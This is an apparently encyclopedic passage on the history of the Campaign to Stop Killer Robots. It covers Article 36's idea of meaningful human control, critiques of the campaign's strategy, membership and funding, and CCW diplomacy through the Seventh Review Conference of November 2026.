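The two cases show why the simplest rules for separating banned weapons from permitted ones fail. Requiring only that a person take part in each attack would permit the red-light system, even though the person adds almost nothing. A ban on any weapon that operates mostly on its own would include the ship's defences, which the participants thought useful and acceptable. They also worried that wherever they drew the line, they would seem to approve of the weapons they didn't ban.

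Article 36 had a phrase for what was missing in the red-light case. In the paper on British policy that it published with the launch, Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the attack.
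- **Action:** a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

The person watching the red light takes a positive step but doesn't know why the light came on, so the system fails on information. The ship is harder to judge. Article 36 wrote that the case for such defences depends on the operator understanding what triggers the sensors and controlling where and for how long the defences run. A captain who switches on a missile defence for ten minutes in open sea knows fairly well what it will shoot at.

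But Article 36 also held that setting a weapon's parameters does not give enough control by itself. A gun that fires at each missile automatically therefore meets the requirement of a positive step only if switching it on counts as starting the attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but said control is no longer meaningful once a machine carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought. It did not say where one attack ends and the next begins, which is the main question for a weapon that patrols for hours.

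In the same paper, Article 36 made a deeper argument for human control. The Ministry of Defence had treated distinction and proportionality as problems that software might solve, probably in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that no formula can determine how much civilian harm is excessive. Lawyers and governments disagree about it, and the law develops as people make these judgments, defend them and choose to comply. A machine that only follows its program does not choose anything, so giving it the decision would change the nature of the law. Like Asaro's argument from rights, this argument does not depend on predicting what software will be able to do.

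Others in the coalition had similar ideas. Goose told the conference that the most important thing was for a human always to be "meaningfully involved" in deciding when to target and fire. The wording was not yet settled, and the research group listed "adequate/meaningful human control/involvement" among its topics.

Article 36 then put the idea of meaningful human control to the CCW's member states at their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 (Article 36, 2014). Moyes joined a discussion of it that month at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. By April 2016 Human Rights Watch saw agreement emerging that the concept should be central to the talks. Moyes (2016) wrote in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control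 over individual attacks" and that others had taken it up in different ways.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague. Article 36 explained in *Human control and autonomous weapons* that it had left the details open to encourage agreement, and in *Evaluating human control* it called the term a "placeholder". This created a risk that governments would accept the phrase but define it in a way that allowed the weapons. Article 36 (2015) told a CCW meeting that it certainly did not see the concept as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016) argued in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses a button without "cognitive clarity or awareness" does not exercise real control.

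The concept also offered a way to write the postponed definition. In its 2016 background paper, Article 36 proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without the necessary forms of human control. Diplomats would then have to agree on what people must do, which is easier to discuss than how intelligent a machine must be to count as autonomous.

With that definition, requiring control is nearly the same as banning the weapons. In a 2018 statement to the CCW's members, Human Rights Watch said that for the campaign the two were "two sides of the same coin", provided the control was "truly meaningful". But the two differ in scope. A rule about control over attacks would cover the red-light system, which a ban on weapons with no human in the loop might miss. At its launch, the campaign had also demanded a ban on developing and producing the weapons, and a rule about how armies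 carry out attacks need not prevent either. Many governments did not see the two demands as equivalent. Rosert and Sauer found in 2020 that most at least paid lip service to human control, while only 30 CCW members supported a ban.

### Criticism of the strategy

Rosert and Sauer tested the campaign's strategy by comparing it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They looked at how each campaign described the problem, whom it mobilised and which forum it chose. Sauer was a member of ICRAC, so the criticism came partly from inside the coalition.

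They did not object to the campaign's coalition-building or its education of diplomats. Their main objection was that it had copied earlier campaigns, although autonomy is a different kind of problem. Landmines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects that cause characteristic injuries, such as lost limbs and blindness. Autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon and switch on for only some tasks. An autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one and cause the same wounds, which makes it difficult to stigmatise.

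Like Gubrud in 2012, they thought the campaign relied too heavily on the claim that robots cannot tell civilians from soldiers. They recommended arguing from human dignity, as they had in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, and asking for a positive duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons.

Both recommendations had been around since the launch, when Goose already favoured the moral argument and Article 36's paper on British policy had called for a "positive obligation" to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Rosert and Sauer's description fits the launch statement, but the campaign's message later moved towards their position. Human Rights Watch told diplomats in 2018 that ethical concerns "trump all" the others. In November 2019 the campaign published elements for a treaty that would maintain meaningful human control and prohibit weapons that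 operate without it, according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*. Rosert and Sauer welcomed the change.

Rosert and Sauer's comparison cannot show that copying earlier campaigns slowed this one down, because both earlier campaigns ended in a treaty and the study includes none that failed. They acknowledge that they cannot say which parts of a strategy matter most. Opposition from the countries developing the weapons might have made progress just as slow whatever the campaign had said.

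The campaign departed from its models in its choice of forum. Landmine and cluster bomb campaigners each left the CCW after one failed conference, but the campaign against killer robots stayed through two conference cycles over ten years, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised it to stay and press for majority voting, because they thought it still had too few states behind it, and no leading government, to succeed elsewhere.

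## Membership and diplomatic results, 2013 to November 2026

The campaign doubled its membership within seven months of the launch, added few organisations over the next four years, and then more than doubled again between April 2018 and November 2019. All the figures in the table come from the campaign itself. The earlier ones are from its review of the first year, statements Wareham read on its behalf at CCW meetings, and her farewell essay. The March 2025 count is from its *Annual Report 2024*. The 2026 figure is a round number from the *About Us* page of its website, though the *Our team* page still has "250+".

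| Date | Member organisations | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | about 24 (implied) | – | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2013 | 48 | 23 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2015 | more than 55 | more than 24 | Stop Killer Robots |
| April 2018 | more than 60 | – | Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2019 | more than 130 | 60 | Stop Killer Robots |
| March 2021 | 172 | 62 | Wareham |
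| March 2025 | 274 | 71 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 2026 | more than 300 | – | Stop Killer Robots |

The launch figure is the least certain. The campaign wrote in November 2013 that its membership had doubled to 48, which implies about 24 in April. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), posted four days after the launch, puts the number at "over twenty". Thirteen members attended the London conference, but this is a minimum because other members may not have attended.

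To join, an NGO only had to endorse the call for a ban and contact the coordinator. Robohub directed individual supporters to a separate appeal by ICRAC. The membership totals therefore show how many groups backed the demand, but are a poor measure of the groups' size or how much work they did. Avaaz, an online campaigning network with nearly 69 million members, counts as one organisation. Between 2019 and March 2025 the number of member organisations doubled but the number of countries rose by only 11, so the coalition grew mostly in countries where it already had members.

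### Staff and money

Isabelle Jones became the campaign's first full-time employee in June 2018, five years after its launch, according to Stop Killer Robots. Clare Conboy joined the same year to handle communications. The campaign also started a small grants programme for its members that year. By March 2025, the programme had paid for projects in 59 countries.

Membership began to rise sharply at about the time the campaign gained staff to recruit NGOs and money to give them grants. The staff and grants may explain the rise, but donors may have funded them because interest in the subject was already growing, in which case membership might have risen anyway.

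In the year to March 2025, most of the coalition's funding came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, paid for outreach and advocacy. The coalition gave members $232,280 in small grants for work in about 25 countries and for several regional and thematic projects, so the average grant was probably under $10,000. It made finding more donors its priority for 2025, which suggests it knew it relied heavily on a few.

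Mines Action Canada had been the campaign's legal and financial sponsor until then. The coalition has since become an association registered in Geneva. Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, has run it since January 2025. Its steering committee still has nine members, but only five were on it at the launch: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada and PAX. Amnesty International and the Egyptian group Protection, both ordinary members in 2013, now have seats.

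### The first diplomatic year

A week after the launch, Christof Heyns, Philip Alston's successor as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on lethal autonomous robots. He listed a wide range of objections to the weapons and called on every state to declare a national moratorium and begin international discussions. A moratorium is weaker than a ban because a government can lift it, but it needs no treaty. National moratoria had been listed at the London outreach workshop among the interim steps that campaigners might ask for.

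Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and 20 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, spoke about the subject there for the first time. None disputed that the weapons needed urgent attention, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and several asked who would be responsible for a robot's actions. Only Britain publicly opposed a ban, repeating that existing law was enough.

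Another 15 states gave their views for the first time by the end of the General Assembly disarmament committee's meetings in October. The campaign reported that they agreed on the need for action, but the only statement it quoted was India's cautious reference to "a need to enhance the understanding of the international community".

The CCW's member states met in Geneva the following month. Their chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a mandate for a four-day meeting of experts in 2014 to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems". He kept the wording broad because states did not yet agree on what the problem was. Eighteen states responded, nearly all in favour. Pakistan came closest to supporting a ban and pointed out that the CCW had prohibited weapons preemptively before. The United States wanted as much time as possible for the discussion. On 15 November the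 members adopted the mandate without objection, and campaigners in the room applauded.

### How much credit the campaign deserves

In its review of the year, the campaign claimed "much of the credit" for drawing attention to the move towards full autonomy in weapons. Some of what happened in 2013 did not depend on the launch. Heyns must have done most of the work on his report before the campaign went public, because people at the London conference already knew that he would present it at the end of May. Simon-Michel drafted the CCW mandate, and France was gathering support for it before the meeting, as UNA-UK (2013) reported that November.

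The campaign thought that diplomats supported the mandate partly because they wanted a new subject to keep the CCW from stalling as the Conference on Disarmament had. The Conference, another negotiating body in Geneva, had done no substantive work since 1997.

Wareham recalls that the founders soon found they were "pushing on an open door", because officials had expected civil society to mobilise and some had hoped it would. This receptiveness makes the campaign's success look easier, but it also supports the campaign's claim to credit. ICRAC's earlier appeals had not been enough to start international talks, and if officials were worried but still waited for NGOs to act, the NGOs made a difference by acting.

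The claim about attention is therefore fair, and Rosert and Sauer found that governments largely agreed with it. The campaign had less influence on the form of the CCW decision, which depended on a willing chair and on no state objecting.

### A forum with a veto

The outreach workshop in London had advised campaigners to study the politics before choosing a forum for treaty negotiations. Wareham recorded its ideas for where to raise the subject in the meantime, which ranged from the Human Rights Council to Comic Con but did not include the CCW. Less than seven months later, the CCW took up the subject, and the campaign called this its most significant milestone.

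The CCW was attractive because the main military powers belonged to it, it had produced the ban on blinding lasers, and NGOs could attend. Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014) reports that Michael Møller, acting head of the UN's Geneva office, told the first expert meeting in May 2014 that there could be "no better forum" given such open participation.

The consensus rule did little harm while states were deciding only whether to talk. Any of the 117 member states could have blocked the 2013 mandate, but the four-day discussion it set up committed them to nothing. The rule was a greater obstacle to negotiating a treaty.

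In November 2015 the campaign told the CCW that one week of talks a year was insufficient. It asked for a formal expert group in 2016 and a negotiating mandate in December 2016, with a treaty to follow within a year or two. States set up the expert group, but in April 2018 the campaign was still asking for negotiations to begin "without delay". By November 2019 the talks took up two weeks a year, which the campaign also called "completely insufficient". It accused a couple of states of abusing consensus, named Russia and the United States as the chief objectors, and urged governments to look for ways forward outside the CCW. It also asked whether the purpose of the talks was to legitimise the weapons.

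Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021, when she moved home to New Zealand, and handed the work to the campaign's staff. She stayed at Human Rights Watch. In a later press release, Amnesty International identified Moyes as coordinator and urged committed states to start a separate process like those on landmines and cluster munitions.

In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference ended without an agreement to negotiate. Kahn (2021) wrote in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that the debate had lasted eight years. In its press release *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states of holding the majority "hostage". It also saw new hope that treaty negotiations would start in 2022, but they did not start that year.

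The General Assembly decides by vote, which offered a partial way round the problem. In December 2024, 166 states supported its second resolution on autonomous weapons, which set up talks in New York the following May. In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The votes showed that few states were openly hostile, but supporting more discussion did not commit a state to accepting a treaty.

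The campaign had always played down the choice of forum. In 2013 it wrote that whether a treaty came from the CCW or from outside the UN "really is not the question". In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* still called the route "less important than starting the process itself". But the CCW's consensus rule kept the process from starting, which is why Human Rights Watch had called in 2025 for negotiations in a forum that decides by vote.

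### From a ban to prohibitions and regulation

The campaign changed its demands while the talks continued. At the launch it had demanded a comprehensive ban. By 2023 it wanted a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In 2025 it urged states to negotiate on the basis of a "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations".

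Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains how such a treaty would work. The treaty would begin with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, followed by the two prohibitions. Every other autonomous weapon would remain legal under rules meant to preserve that control. For example, operators might have to understand how the system works and be able to intervene, and the rules might limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target it could operate.

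Under this proposal, a ship could keep its automatic missile defences if the crew controlled them properly. The treaty would ban a sentry gun that picked out people by their heat or shape, even if its operator understood it well, because Human Rights Watch considers it dehumanising for a machine to reduce a person to data. It would also apply to policing, as people at the legal workshop in London had wanted.

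The new demand is easier to defend. The campaign can now reply to Anderson and Waxman that a robot attacking submarines would need rules, not necessarily a ban. It also no longer has to exempt Phalanx and Iron Dome as "automatic". But the diplomats were not prepared to ban weapons that target people, and in August 2026 the campaign complained that the CCW's draft text did not address such weapons.

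The word "preemptive" had meanwhile become hard to use. The campaign wrote that month that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. The Associated Press was more cautious in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). It attributed to activists the claim that drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few cases, and added that they had not been widely deployed.

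### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. The decision then passed to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

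Governments arrived with very different proposals:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on a binding protocol, and the conference's chair proposed two years for them.
- Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would bind anyone.
- The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

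In May 2013, Britain was the only state to oppose a ban in public. By 2026 it had moved to the middle, if The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) is right. That report, by Reuters, relied on Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch for its account of the three countries' proposal.

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its own tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the same 98 states more loosely, as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

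The majority could not use its numbers to keep the wording it wanted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports give the same result.

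The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Its members instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". That is mostly true, since either can still veto a binding text. But the United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, and two years with the legal form undecided is closer to what Britain, France and Germany had proposed.

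The campaign called the decision a "watered-down mandate", and van Rooijen said that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, as Britain had in 2013. The United States made its fullest case in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty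 would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it.

The argument about civilians is the most serious, and the campaign has faced it since the London conference. The argument from speed is weaker, because the United States wanted five years to write voluntary rules, while the chair had proposed two years for a binding protocol. And every arms treaty, including the CCW's own protocols, creates separate rules for its members.

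Russia said less about its reasons. It raised procedural objections and referred to an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Delegates also heard that the Russian negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada commented under Løvold's article that the paths to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW". But Article 8 of the convention, which the campaign had pointed to in August, may offer one. It allows any member to propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the 128 members (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That is just enough if almost all of them would also vote to go ahead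 over the objections of Russia and the United States.
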